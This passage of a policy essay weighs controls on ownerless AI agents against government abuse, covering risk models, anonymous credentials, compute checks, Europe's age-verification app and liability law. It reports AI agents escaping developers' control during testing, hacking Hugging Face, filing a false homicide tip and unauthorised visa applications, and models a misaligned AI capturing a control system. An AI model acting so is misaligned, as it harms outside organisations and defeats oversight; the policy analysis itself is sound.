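If each developer has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1% with one developer, about 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred. One careless developer can cause a catastrophe by mistake even if the other ninety-nine are careful, whereas a tyrant has to defeat everyone who would resist. This argument is the best reply to Caplan and Forethought, and it applies Bostrom's reasoning about technologies that let a few people cause devastation.

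The calculation assumes that nobody can contain a disaster once it starts. If other developers and defenders stopped nine out of ten, $p$ would fall to 0.1% and the risk from a hundred developers to about 10%. Some of the defenders would be those same developers, so having more developers means both more dangerous releases and more people able to respond to them. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether attack or defence has the advantage. A hundred laboratories may be much worse than one if the threat is a virus designed to spread before anyone notices it, but banks with good AI of their own can do a lot against fraud by self-funding agents.

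Forethought acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example because a takeover by AI or the spread of world-ending technology might matter more than power concentration. Its analysts put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, and say that many others put it higher. Someone who put it at 50% could accept all their reasoning about coups and still want a single AI project.

Policy on open-weight models involves the same conflict. The Institute for Law & AI notes in *Mapping AI Policy* that spreading such models could ease worries about concentrated power but make it harder to enforce rules or limit what malicious people can do. For some dangerous capabilities, Forethought recommends giving access to several government bodies, auditors and safety institutes, but not to the public. This protects against a lone insider better than exclusive access does, and against a lone attacker better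 than public release does.

### Whose liberty for whose safety

In *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003, reprinted in the 2017 collection *Civil Rights and Security*), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron questioned the idea, implied by talk of trading liberty for safety, that each person gives up some freedom and gets some protection in return. He wrote it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when most people seemed to accept that some adjustment of civil liberties was inevitable.

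Waldron asked who would do the adjusting. A majority may gain security by restricting the liberties of a few. In the earlier example of a detector that searches a billion accounts for ownerless agents, about a million people face false alarms and everyone else gives up little beyond some privacy. Most voters could reasonably favour the detector, and its average effect could be positive, even if people with unusual habits or no identity documents repeatedly lost their accounts. The average effect doesn't show whether that is fair. If the majority had to compensate the people it wrongly shut out, it would at least have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the cost of compensation.

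He also noted that reducing citizens' liberty gives the government more power. People may gain protection from rogue agents but lose protection from officials, so the tradeoff is partly between two kinds of safety.

In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, the political theorist Tamar Meisels argues the opposite. In classical social contract theory, people accept government in order to be safe, and personal safety is a precondition of liberty, so the two can't be weighed against each other. Waldron's *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)* (2009) similarly considers whether people can enjoy any rights without security. The argument that liberty depends on safety strongly supports controls that prevent mass deaths, but gives much less support to controls that prevent spam. It also applies to safety from one's own government.

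Julian Sanchez (2011) objects that the image of a balance between safety and liberty makes every gain on one side look like a loss on the other. Repairing the software flaws that rogue agents exploit makes people safer with almost no loss of liberty. The bulk collection of American phone records took privacy from nearly everyone and produced almost no intelligence. Sagar (2009) argues in *Who Holds the Balance?* that people can often correct an abuse only after it has happened, and that a government's control of state secrets may prevent even that. The officials who claim to have struck the right balance may be the only people with the information to judge that claim.

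### A model of two risks

One way to allow for Waldron's point about government power is to count abuse as a danger alongside rogue AI. Let $B$ be the probability, over some fixed period, that rogue agents cause a catastrophe if governments impose no new controls. Suppose that an abuse of power would be equally bad, and that the numbers, all invented, are these:

- **No new controls:** the rogue risk is $B$ and the abuse risk is 1%.
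- **Moderate controls,** such as identity checks on large cloud accounts: the rogue risk is $0.5B$ and the abuse risk 1.5%.
- **Pervasive controls,** such as permits for every capable chip and monitoring of nearly all accounts: the rogue risk is $0.375B$ and the abuse risk 5%.

Adding the two risks gives the expected number of catastrophes under each policy. If $B$ is 10%, the totals are 11% with no controls, 6.5% with moderate ones and 8.75% with pervasive ones. Moderate controls beat none when

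$$0.5B + 1.5\% < B + 1\%, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad B > 1\%$$

and pervasive controls beat moderate ones when

$$0.375B + 5\% < 0.5B + 1.5\%, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad B > 28\%$$

Moderate controls are therefore best across a wide range of values of $B$. This result depends on the assumption of diminishing returns, under which going from moderate to pervasive controls removes only another eighth of $B$ but adds 3.5 percentage points of abuse risk. If pervasive controls instead cut the rogue risk to $0.1B$, they would be better once $B$ passed 8.75%. Such a large cut is doubtful, though, because small agents can run on home computers.

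The wide middle range also does not show that any particular moderate control is worth having. If ownerless agents could easily avoid a registration rule, the rule might leave $B$ almost unchanged, and it would then fail the comparison with having no controls.

### Linked risks and permanent abuses

The basic model treats the two risks as separate, but a misaligned AI that captured a central control system would connect them. Suppose that pervasive controls create this extra danger and that its probability is $kB$, since it too depends on how likely AI is to go rogue. Pervasive controls then beat moderate ones only when

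$$B > \frac{3.5\%}{0.125-k}$$

If $k$ is 0.0625, the threshold doubles to 56%. Once $k$ reaches 0.125, the new danger cancels the whole extra benefit, so pervasive controls are never best, however high $B$ is. Greater fear of rogue AI then no longer supports a single system, because the same fear applies to that system.

Rogue AI could also lead to abuses of power, which favours controls. Forethought expects loss of control over AI to be one source of the kind of upheaval that makes coups more likely. If one rogue catastrophe in five led to an abuse of power, preventing rogue catastrophes would also prevent some abuses, and both thresholds would fall.

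Permanence matters even more. If an abuse nobody could undo is $w$ times as bad as a rogue catastrophe, the thresholds become $w$% and $28w$%. Pervasive controls then can't be justified when $w$ exceeds about 3.6, because their threshold is above 100%.

| Assumption | Moderate controls are best when $B$ is above | Pervasive controls are best when $B$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 1% | 28% |
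| A misaligned AI may capture the pervasive system ($k = 0.125$) | 1% | Never |
| One rogue catastrophe in five leads to an abuse | 0.8% | 23% |
| An abuse is four times as bad | 4% | Never |
| A rogue catastrophe is four times as bad | 0.25% | 7% |

The last two rows largely explain why sensible people disagree. Societies can repair the damage from fraud and disrupted services, so someone who expects ownerless agents to cause these harms has good reason to weigh a permanent dictatorship more heavily. Someone who fears that a superintelligence will kill everyone is worried about a harm just as permanent as dictatorship. The incidents of 2026 give no reason to put $B$ near 28% for ownerless agents, so the case for pervasive controls must depend on the fear of superintelligence.

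The risk of permanence is also a reason to start with moderate controls. A government can tighten them later, but citizens may be unable to loosen pervasive controls once the people who run them no longer answer to anyone. Bostrom's worry about starting too late still applies, but governments could prepare narrower tools in advance, such as a tested procedure for getting cloud providers to shut down a reported agent quickly, without giving any office the power to switch off everyone else's systems.

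## Enforcing the rules without mass surveillance

Even narrow controls need checks, and most checks record who went through them. A later government can use those records for new purposes, as the FBI did when it searched foreign-intelligence data for information on protesters and political donors. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been designing checks that record much less.

### Chaum's alternative to one number for everything

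The cryptographer David Chaum warned in *Security without Identification* (1985) that computers were laying the foundation for a "dossier society". People gave the same name and identification number to shops, banks and tax offices, so those organisations could combine their records. More linked databases and national identity cards would reduce fraud but make this problem worse. Chaum proposed that people use a different random number, a "digital pseudonym", with each organisation, and keep track of these numbers on a computer the size of a credit card.

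A shop would still need a reason to trust a pseudonym. Chaum's solution was the blind signature, which he explained with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A customer seals a blank slip inside, and the bank stamps the outside. The carbon copies the stamp onto the slip, making it worth a dollar. When a shop later deposits the slip, the bank recognises its stamp but can't tell which envelope the slip came from.

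Arithmetic can replace the envelope. The bank publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. Every result is the remainder after division by $N$. To get a signature on a note numbered $m$, the customer picks a random number $r$:

$$\underbrace{m\,r^{e}}_{\text{customer sends}} \;\rightarrow\; \underbrace{(m\,r^{e})^{d} = m^{d}\,r}_{\text{bank returns}} \;\rightarrow\; \underbrace{m^{d}}_{\text{customer divides by } r}$$

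With $N=33$, $e=3$, $d=7$, $m=5$ and $r=2$, the customer sends 7, the bank returns 28, and the customer divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check this signature, because $14^3$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The bank saw 7 and 28, but the shop deposits 5 and 14. For any other valid note, some value of $r$ would also have produced the 7, so the bank cannot tell which note it signed, however fast its computers are. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anyone could work out $d$ from numbers this small.

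Chaum used the same idea to stop people from posing as several customers. An "is-a-person" organisation would take each person's thumbprint, check that it wasn't already on file, and give out one blind signature. Other organisations would accept only pseudonyms that carried the signature. The "is-a-person" organisation could not connect the thumbprints to anything else.

Chaum also worked out how to penalise people without naming them. A credit agency gives a customer a credential worth $100 of credit, and she passes it to a shop. Once she has paid, the shop gives her a second credential to return to the agency. If she never returns it, the agency gives her no more credit, but it doesn't learn which shop she failed to pay. Chaum accepted that the system could not stop someone from obtaining something lawfully and handing it to another person, or from going "underground" after an abuse.

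### One credential from issue to revocation

An anonymous credential is a signed digital statement that lets its holder prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are. Modern designs combine Chaum's ideas with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

A ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the back illustrates how such a proof can work. A woman who claims to have the key enters by the left or right passage while a friend waits outside, unable to see which one she takes. The friend then calls out the side she must come out of. Without the key, she would succeed only half the time, and she would pass 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts. If she passes them all, the friend is convinced she has the key without seeing it.

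Suppose that the marketplace where the hobbyist looks for bicycle parts allows one account per person. A typical design would work like this:

1. **Issue.** She shows her passport to an issuer, perhaps a bank or a government office. Her phone creates a long random secret, $k$. The issuer signs it blindly, together with a serial number that it records next to her name.
2. **Show.** The marketplace sends her phone a random number. The phone answers with a proof that it holds a secret signed by an approved issuer. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
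3. **Tag.** The phone also sends a tag, $t = H(k, \text{site})$, and proves that it used the signed secret to make it. $H$ is a scrambling function that nobody can practically run backwards. The same person always gets the same tag at this marketplace, so she can't open a second account.
4. **Ban.** If she cheats a seller, the marketplace blocks her tag. Getting a new email address doesn't help her.
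5. **Revoke.** If a thief takes her phone, she tells the issuer, which puts her serial number on a public list. Every later proof has to show that the credential's serial number is not on the list, again without revealing the number.

| Step | What the issuer learns | What the marketplace learns |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Her name, and that she has a credential | Nothing |
| Show | Nothing | That somebody with a valid credential is visiting |
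| Tag | Nothing | Whether the same person has an account already |
| Ban | Nothing, unless the marketplace reports it | That it has banned this person |
| Revoke | That her credential is no longer safe | That a proof has failed, but not why or whose |

Two websites that compare records can't tell that they share a user, because her tag is different at each site. If the issuer chose $k$, however, it could compute every customer's tag at every site, so the scheme would hide customers from the marketplace but not from the issuer.

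The credential also protects only the information that passes through it. The marketplace still sees her internet address unless she conceals it, and the AI agents that matched forum users to their LinkedIn pages used what people had written. A credential from an issuer with only 40 customers shows that its holder is one of those 40 people.

### Credentials for people and for their agents

Capable chatbots revived the idea of Chaum's is-a-person organisation. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments or other trusted institutions give each person at most one credential, which would produce a separate pseudonym at every site. The credential would show that a person is behind an account but not that the person is typing, so it would limit automation without preventing it. A fleet of 1,200 agents, the size of OpenAI's in July, would need the credentials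 of 1,200 people to open one account per agent on a single website.

World, which Sam Altman co-founded, is the best-known private scheme of this kind. It gives a credential to people who let a device scan their irises. It launched in 2023, before the paper, and Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting scans in March 2024. Europe's governments have since built similar cryptography into an age check, which shows that someone is old enough but not that they have only one account.

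A person can let an agent use her credential within set limits. The hobbyist's phone could sign a mandate specifying the agent's public key, the marketplace, a €100 limit and an expiry date, and attach it to her tag. The marketplace would then know that the agent acts for someone it can ban. If the agent made ten copies of itself, they would all carry the same tag, so the marketplace could apply the €100 limit to them together. This deals with the copying problem in agent registries on a single site, but not across several.

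*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and others, describes how to add signed mandates to the login systems that websites already use. Those systems usually tell the website who the user is. Mandates that keep the principal anonymous still appear to be only a design that no large service accepts.

### Proofs about computing power

A regulator enforcing a compute rule wants to know what happened inside a machine, while the machine's owner wants to protect customers and trade secrets.

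One answer is attested hardware, in which a chip signs a statement about the software running on it. A cloud company could publish a program that adds up each customer's chip-hours and reports only the total. The chip's signature would show the regulator that the company was running that program unaltered. Nvidia's H100 can already produce such statements. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that its protected mode slowed most ordinary chatbot queries by less than 7%.

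The signature can be trusted only if the key inside the machine stays secret. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from current processors by attaching a device costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. Because the attack requires physical access, attestation works better for a large cloud company with a reputation to lose than for a hostile owner who keeps the machines in his own building.

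With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can show that a particular model gave a particular answer without publishing the weights or relying on a trusted chip. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their method took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At $2 an hour for a chip, that is up to 50 cents for work that would otherwise take about a second and cost about a twentieth of a cent. Newer methods are faster, but even a fast proof shows only that a particular computation took place, not that the machine did nothing else.

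Inspectors could also check a sample. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training, and that inspectors later repeat randomly chosen stretches to see whether the developer's records are true. If a share $q$ of the recorded stretches breaks the rules, checking $n$ of them finds at least one violation with probability

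$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 1% of the stretches of a developer's computing work break the rules, 300 random checks will find at least one violation 95% of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of stretches, so if there were a million, inspectors would see only 0.03% of the work. But they would have to know about every chip, because they can't sample work done on an undeclared cluster.

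Tags could also address a gap in customer checks for cloud computing. An operator can rent one server of eight H100s from each of 50 providers and look small to all of them. If the tag depended on the words "cloud computing, December 2026" instead of the provider's name, the operator would have the same tag everywhere, and a shared ledger would show one customer with 400 H100s. The providers would not learn the customer's name, but they could link all of its rentals within the month. The US rule on remote access calls for information about customers, so a data centre could satisfy it this way only if officials agreed to accept proofs instead.

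### What these checks cost and who uses them

Checks on people are quick and cheap. Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google showed in *Anonymous credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that a phone can produce a zero-knowledge proof from an ordinary digital driving licence in about 1.2 seconds. The Spanish company hashID says it completed an age check on an Apple Watch in 2.4 seconds and wants to charge less than one euro cent per check (Biometric Update, *hashID launches digital wallet with privacy-first age checks and encrypted messaging*).

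| Check | Reported cost | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-signed token showing that a device is genuine | Too small for users to notice | On Apple's phones since 2022 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of age | 1 to 3 seconds | In several wallet apps |
| Attested chip | Under 7% slowdown on most queries | Available to cloud customers |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a chatbot's answer | Up to 15 minutes in 2024 | Research |
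| Sampled checks on training | No measurement at full scale | Proposal |

Some services have used such credentials for years. Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* reports that Dutch healthcare, government and education use the company's zero-knowledge proofs every day. Yivi competes with the European Commission's app, but its claim about its own product is easy to check. ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials* (2025) reports that engineers at the nonprofit, which runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, spent most of 2025 developing proofs that work from credentials.

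The cheapest checks are those on ordinary people, while the checks that would reveal most about large computing projects are still expensive or untried. A government that wanted quick results would therefore have a reason to start with the checks on ordinary people.

### Europe's age-verification app

The European Commission's age-verification app is a large public test of whether such a check can work. A user proves her age once, with a passport or identity card or through a trusted party such as her bank, and websites then learn only whether she is over a given age. The Swedish company Scytáles and Deutsche Telekom led the project, which cost about €4 million, according to Philenews' *Προβλήματα ασφάλειας στο ευρωπαϊκό Kids Wallet*.

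On 15 April 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced that the app was technically ready. Paul Moore, a security consultant, then showed that he could get past its protections in under two minutes. 24 Kanal's *ЄС запустив додаток для перевірки віку користувачів* (2026) explains what he found:

- The app kept the user's encrypted PIN in a settings file, with no cryptographic link to the credentials that the PIN was supposed to protect. Someone holding the phone could delete the PIN, choose a new one and use the owner's credentials.
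- The limit on wrong guesses was a counter in the same file, which the attacker could reset to zero.
- The fingerprint or face check was a switch in that file, which the attacker could turn off.

The app could also leave a passport photo in the phone's storage after an error, according to Cryptoast's *L'application de vérification d'âge de l'UE compromise en 2 minutes* (2026).

The Commission replied that Moore had tested a demonstration version of the EU's age verification app and that it had fixed the flaw, but Moore said he had used the latest public code. Biometric Update's *New version of EU age verification app to follow biometrics bypass* reports that a spokesman promised constant updates. Amprazis (2026), in *Επαλήθευση ηλικίας στην ΕΕ*, reports that by August a researcher claimed to have bypassed the app twice.

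These mistakes were in ordinary software, and none of them broke the cryptography. The developers can correct them, and they were found quickly because the code was public. But the security of a check depends on the phone it runs on as well as on the mathematics. 24 Kanal also reports a flaw from March that left no way to confirm that a passport check had taken place on the user's own device.

The French cryptographer Olivier Blazy raised a problem that no update fixes. He said he could install the app and prove that he is an adult, and his nephew could then unlock the phone and use it. The usual remedy is to ask for a face or fingerprint scan with every proof. *Europe's Age Verification Push Raises Privacy Issues Beyond Data Confidentiality* (van Gend, 2026) notes that people may find this intrusive even if the scan never leaves the phone.

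It is also unclear how much the app will use zero-knowledge cryptography. Yivi reports that only one version includes it and that the specification labels the feature experimental and unreviewed. *Technical issues with Age Attestation that make it a bad idea* (Babenhauserheide, 2026) reports that in July the specification recommended zero-knowledge proofs but did not require them. It adds that the designers had postponed revocation and that users would need new credentials every three months.

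### Europe's identity wallet

EU law requires every member state to offer a free digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026, and banks, telecoms companies, large platforms and others must accept it a year later, according to Mondaq's *The European Digital Identity Wallet Now Has A Timetable* (2026). The wallet will hold identity cards, driving licences and diplomas, show users which organisations received their data, and let them report excessive requests.

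Most wallets will use selective disclosure, which lets the holder reveal only some facts. techUK's *One Fact, Not Your Whole ID* compares this to putting each fact in its own sealed envelope. The issuer signs a list of the envelopes' fingerprints, and the holder hands over the list with only the envelopes she chooses. A car rental company could learn that a customer is over 18 without learning her address.

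But the issuer's signature is the same each time, so the rental company and an online shop can compare signatures and discover that they share a customer. Under EU law, such tracking should not be possible. The signature also shows which country or provider issued the credential.

The current answer is to issue many copies, each with a different signature, and use each once. Someone who proves something ten times a day would need 900 copies every three months. The cryptographer Anja Lehmann calls this expensive and cumbersome, and notes that it doesn't protect users from the issuer, which knows who received every copy. She concludes in her slides that the design doesn't meet the law's requirement, but that anonymous credentials could.

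Desmarais reports in *Europe’s Digital Wallets May Be More Traceable Than Intended* that cryptographers disagree about whether governments should launch the wallets before requiring better privacy techniques. Jaap-Henk Hoepman of Radboud University warns that optional protection is weak, because a website could refuse to support the private method and insist on the traceable one. This is a strong argument for requiring websites to accept the private method.

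The launch of the EU digital identity wallet will be late and uneven. In October only Italy, Greece and Denmark considered themselves ready, six countries had test versions, 17 were still working on theirs and Bulgaria admitted it would miss the deadline, according to El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026). A Latvian official says in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) that practically no country will meet it. Romania plans a test version on 22 December and a public launch on 14 January (Biometric Update, *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*, 2026). By November no national wallet was on the Commission's list of certified wallets, and formal certification may take until late 2027, according to Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying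 parties*.

Europe had a law, public money and years to prepare, yet its privacy protections still lag behind what cryptographers can build. A government trying to introduce anonymous credentials within months in response to an incident with rogue agents would probably do worse.

### Who gets a credential

Somebody has to decide who counts as a person, an adult or a citizen, and cryptography doesn't affect that decision. EFF's *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025) observes that people can't create their own government ID or control how the state issues it. In Romania, holders of the new electronic identity card can enrol in the wallet remotely from January, while holders of the older card must wait until the spring and enrol in person. People without documents or a suitable smartphone may not be able to enrol at all.

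Having several independent issuers would make it harder to exclude someone. But if ten issuers each give out one credential per person and don't compare lists, one person can have ten accounts on the same site. Comparing lists would bring them close to being one issuer. Ten accounts per person could be acceptable on a site that only needs to limit swarms of agents, but not in a voting scheme.

Phone makers can also become gatekeepers. The developers of the Commission's app planned to use Google and Apple services to confirm that the app and the phone were genuine. In the project's public discussion *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, a contributor urged them to drop the idea. Van Gend reports that Germany's wallet also needs a Google or Apple account. People who run a free operating system, or whose account Google or Apple has closed, might then be unable to prove their age to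 another company.

People may have to use the technology more often as it improves. Van Gend argues that once proofs are effortless, shops and websites will ask for them everywhere, as restaurants and other venues did with Covid certificates. HashID's founder expects nobody to pay much for a yes-or-no answer about age, which suggests that the price will no longer discourage unnecessary requests. In September the Commission proposed extending age checks to app stores, games and AI services, with the wallets as the long-term method (Burt, 2026, *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance*).

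The wallet is voluntary, and Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that people who decline it must not suffer a disadvantage. Van Gend argues that a proposal from the European Banking Authority on money-laundering checks already undermines this. In the same article, 438 security and privacy scientists call it "dangerous and socially unacceptable" to introduce large-scale access control without understanding its effects. Their objection applies even if the checks are perfectly private.

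### Anonymity and responsibility

A website can ban someone who uses an anonymous credential, but a victim who wants compensation needs a name. A scheme can provide one by including the holder's identity in each proof, encrypted so that several keyholders must act together to read it. If three of five independent keyholders must agree, no single official can unmask a critic. The system is then no longer anonymous in Chaum's sense, because privacy depends on how the keyholders behave and on the law that governs them.

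Legislators can also change the design later. They could make issuers create each secret $k$ and keep a copy, or order an update that makes phones hand over their secrets. The update would expose past visits as well as future ones, because a phone has to keep $k$ to produce the same tag each time. Officials who obtained $k$ could compute the holder's tag at every site and search the sites' old records for it. A proof of age without a tag would leave them no tag to match. For other uses, phones could replace their secrets every year and delete the old ones, which would limit how far back officials could look but would also let banned users return.

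It is harder to prevent people from lending their credentials. A person paid to stand in for an AI agent can pass on a credential as easily as a name. Giving each credential only one tag per site limits this, because the same credential can't support a hundred accounts at one marketplace. But anonymity also protects the stand-in, because a court couldn't identify anyone to question unless the keyholders opened the record.

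Anonymous credentials therefore suit rules such as "one account per person" or "no children on this site" better than rules about who pays for damage. A tag and a spending limit might be enough for someone renting a single chip for a weekend. A customer who rents hundreds of chips can reasonably give a name, as large bank customers already do.

None of these measures work on an agent that is never asked for proof, such as an ownerless agent running an open-weight model on a home computer or a hijacked server. Somebody still has to notice what it is doing and report it.

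## Legal limits and narrower alternatives

Whoever receives such a report needs some power to act on it, perhaps to close an account or inspect a customer's records. Legislators can limit that power in the law that creates it. They can also choose measures that don't need a central registry, such as making developers pay for the damage their agents do.

### Limits on the people who run the controls

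The simplest limit is a stated purpose. A law could let officials search cloud customers' records only to find AI agents that nobody is responsible for, so that police couldn't use the same records to find the organisers of a protest. The limit fails if officials stretch its wording, as they did with "relevant" under section 215 of the Patriot Act, or if it covers the collection of records but not later searches. Officials have less reason to stretch the wording if courts exclude evidence from searches made for any other purpose.

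Judicial approval stops an official from opening a critic's records on a hunch, because a judge must first see evidence about that person. This protection is weak if judges hear only the government's side, or approve general procedures instead of individual searches. It also fails when there are too many requests, because a million would keep dozens of judges busy for a year. Requiring approval for each case therefore limits how many people officials can investigate, which may be its main benefit.

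An expiry date makes legislators vote again on a power that may no longer be justified. Since 2001, expiry dates on American surveillance powers have more often led to changes in those powers than to their end. An expiry date could backfire if the law required chips with built-in locks that need regular permits. If the law lapsed and nobody sent new permits, the chips would stop, so legislators would have to renew the law to keep data centres running. To prevent this, the law would have to make manufacturers issue permanent permits on the day it expired.

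Raising a threshold as technology improves stops a rule for a few large companies from gradually covering everyone, which happened with the $10,000 cash-reporting rule. In 2023, Hadfield and her co-authors proposed a registry of AI models with a threshold just above the largest model then available, and they expected the threshold to move. They chose that point because government knew little about anything beyond it, and they did not claim that danger began there. But a rising threshold would also let more ownerless agents run below it. If the threshold doubled every two years while the hardware an agent needed halved every year, 64 times as many copies would fit below it after four years.

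Splitting custody means one body holds the records, a second decides who may see them and a third can revoke a registration. An official who wanted to silence a newspaper could not then search its file for a pretext. This protection disappears if one person can dismiss the heads of all three bodies.

An appeal helps the newspaper only if it comes soon enough. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Revocation could work the same way, with an exception that lets officials suspend an agent for, say, three days in an emergency. If only one revocation in a hundred hit an ownerless agent, suspending agents before a hearing would shut out 99 honest principals for every ownerless agent stopped. A hearing also tests the official's claim that an agent has no principal, because a principal turning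 up is strong evidence against it. Appeals fail when they cost too much or when officials keep their reasons secret.

Published error rates show when a power is used mostly against innocent people. American judges and prosecutors already have to report every criminal wiretap, and the published figures include how many of the intercepted conversations were incriminating. Figures on revocations could also reveal favouritism. If opposition newspapers made up one in a thousand registrants, chance would produce about one revocation in 1,000 against them, so 20 would need an explanation. However, an agency that counts its own errors can undercount them, and people who never appeal are missing from the figures. Outside testers would help with both problems.

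### California's case against OpenAI

Measures that give officials less power need fewer of these limits. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes tests for policies that prepare for AI systems able to automate AI research. Two of them apply equally well here. A policy should have few downsides if the danger never arrives, and it should not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

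Developer liability does well on both tests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also leads the Trump administration's work on AI, endorsed the principle in October, saying of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, 2026). He has also argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports.

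A court in San Francisco will test part of that view. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls it the first state lawsuit specifically about cyberattacks by the company's agents. Bonta rejects the idea that nobody was responsible. He told reporters that accounts of the attack had evoked "science fiction fantasies", and blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

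According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems. It also claims that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a whole community, because its potential harm outweighs its social value.

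California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. The figure comes from OpenAI's reports to the state and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

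The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents and held both named companies liable, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million people as misled, the total would be $5 billion. The more predictable effect would come from a court order, which according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) would force the company to monitor its agents and secure its test environments.

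Other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Oregon filed a claim for at least $2.035 billion on 17 November, mainly over harm to children, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). Eight more states sued in October, and they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models share human values (Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*). A judge who granted that request would be deciding which AI research may go ahead, so even liability law can start to work like licensing.

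### Strict liability and insurance

In its nuisance claim, California has to argue over whether the testing was worth the risk, a question that would not arise under strict liability. Legislators would not need to specify precautions, because the developer, who knows the system best, would pay for any harm caused by leaving out a useful one.

This works only while the developer can pay. Let $x$ be the cost of a precaution, $\Delta p$ the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, $H$ the harm and $A$ the developer's assets. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution when

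$$x < \Delta p \times \min(H, A)$$

Suppose a $3 million precaution lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents $5 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But a start-up with $100 million can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $500,000 in expected losses, and the start-up skips it.

Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would expect to pay out $5 million less if the start-up took the precaution, and could lower the premium by about that much. The start-up would then spend the $3 million. But the insurer has to be able to check that the precaution was taken and to estimate probabilities for accidents with almost no history. It may refuse to cover the worst cases. American nuclear operators solve part of that problem by buying private insurance and sharing larger losses through a common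 pool, but the law caps what they owe, which leaves victims or taxpayers to bear the rest.

A common fund could also compensate victims when no defendant can. Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers finance through a levy, pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. A levy on AI developers and cloud companies could do the same for victims of ownerless agents. The fund would not stop any agents, but it would address the complaint that victims have nobody to sue.

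### Incident reports and the Super Intelligence Force

Courts act after the damage, whereas a prompt report of a breach can warn the next victim. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy, with Clayton as its chair. It reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)), and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. According to Hindustan Times, its charter covers civil liberties, the dangers of excessive regulation, and whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

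The Force held its first meeting in the week of 12 October. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Clayton says the Force has also set out how to implement the White House accord. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the Force has no durable strategy authorised by Congress.

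It is unclear whether the Force's first instruction to the industry was legally binding. *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes an order of 10 October to report runaway agents to federal officials immediately or face the consequences, and treats it as binding. The order came days after Anthropic disclosed its model's false homicide tip, which the company had kept from the Philadelphia police for more than two months. But according to MeriTalk, the Force was still considering mandatory reporting a week later, so the order probably carried more political than legal weight.

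Clayton's own example shows why reports are useful. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. After officials learned of this, they told the company to help the affected organizations fix their systems.

Liability gives developers a reason to keep quiet, however. California's complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Suppose an incident costs a developer $L$ in damages if it becomes known, the chance that outsiders would discover it is $q$, and the penalty for hiding it is $S$. The developer does better to report when

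$$L < q\,(L+S), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad S > L\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

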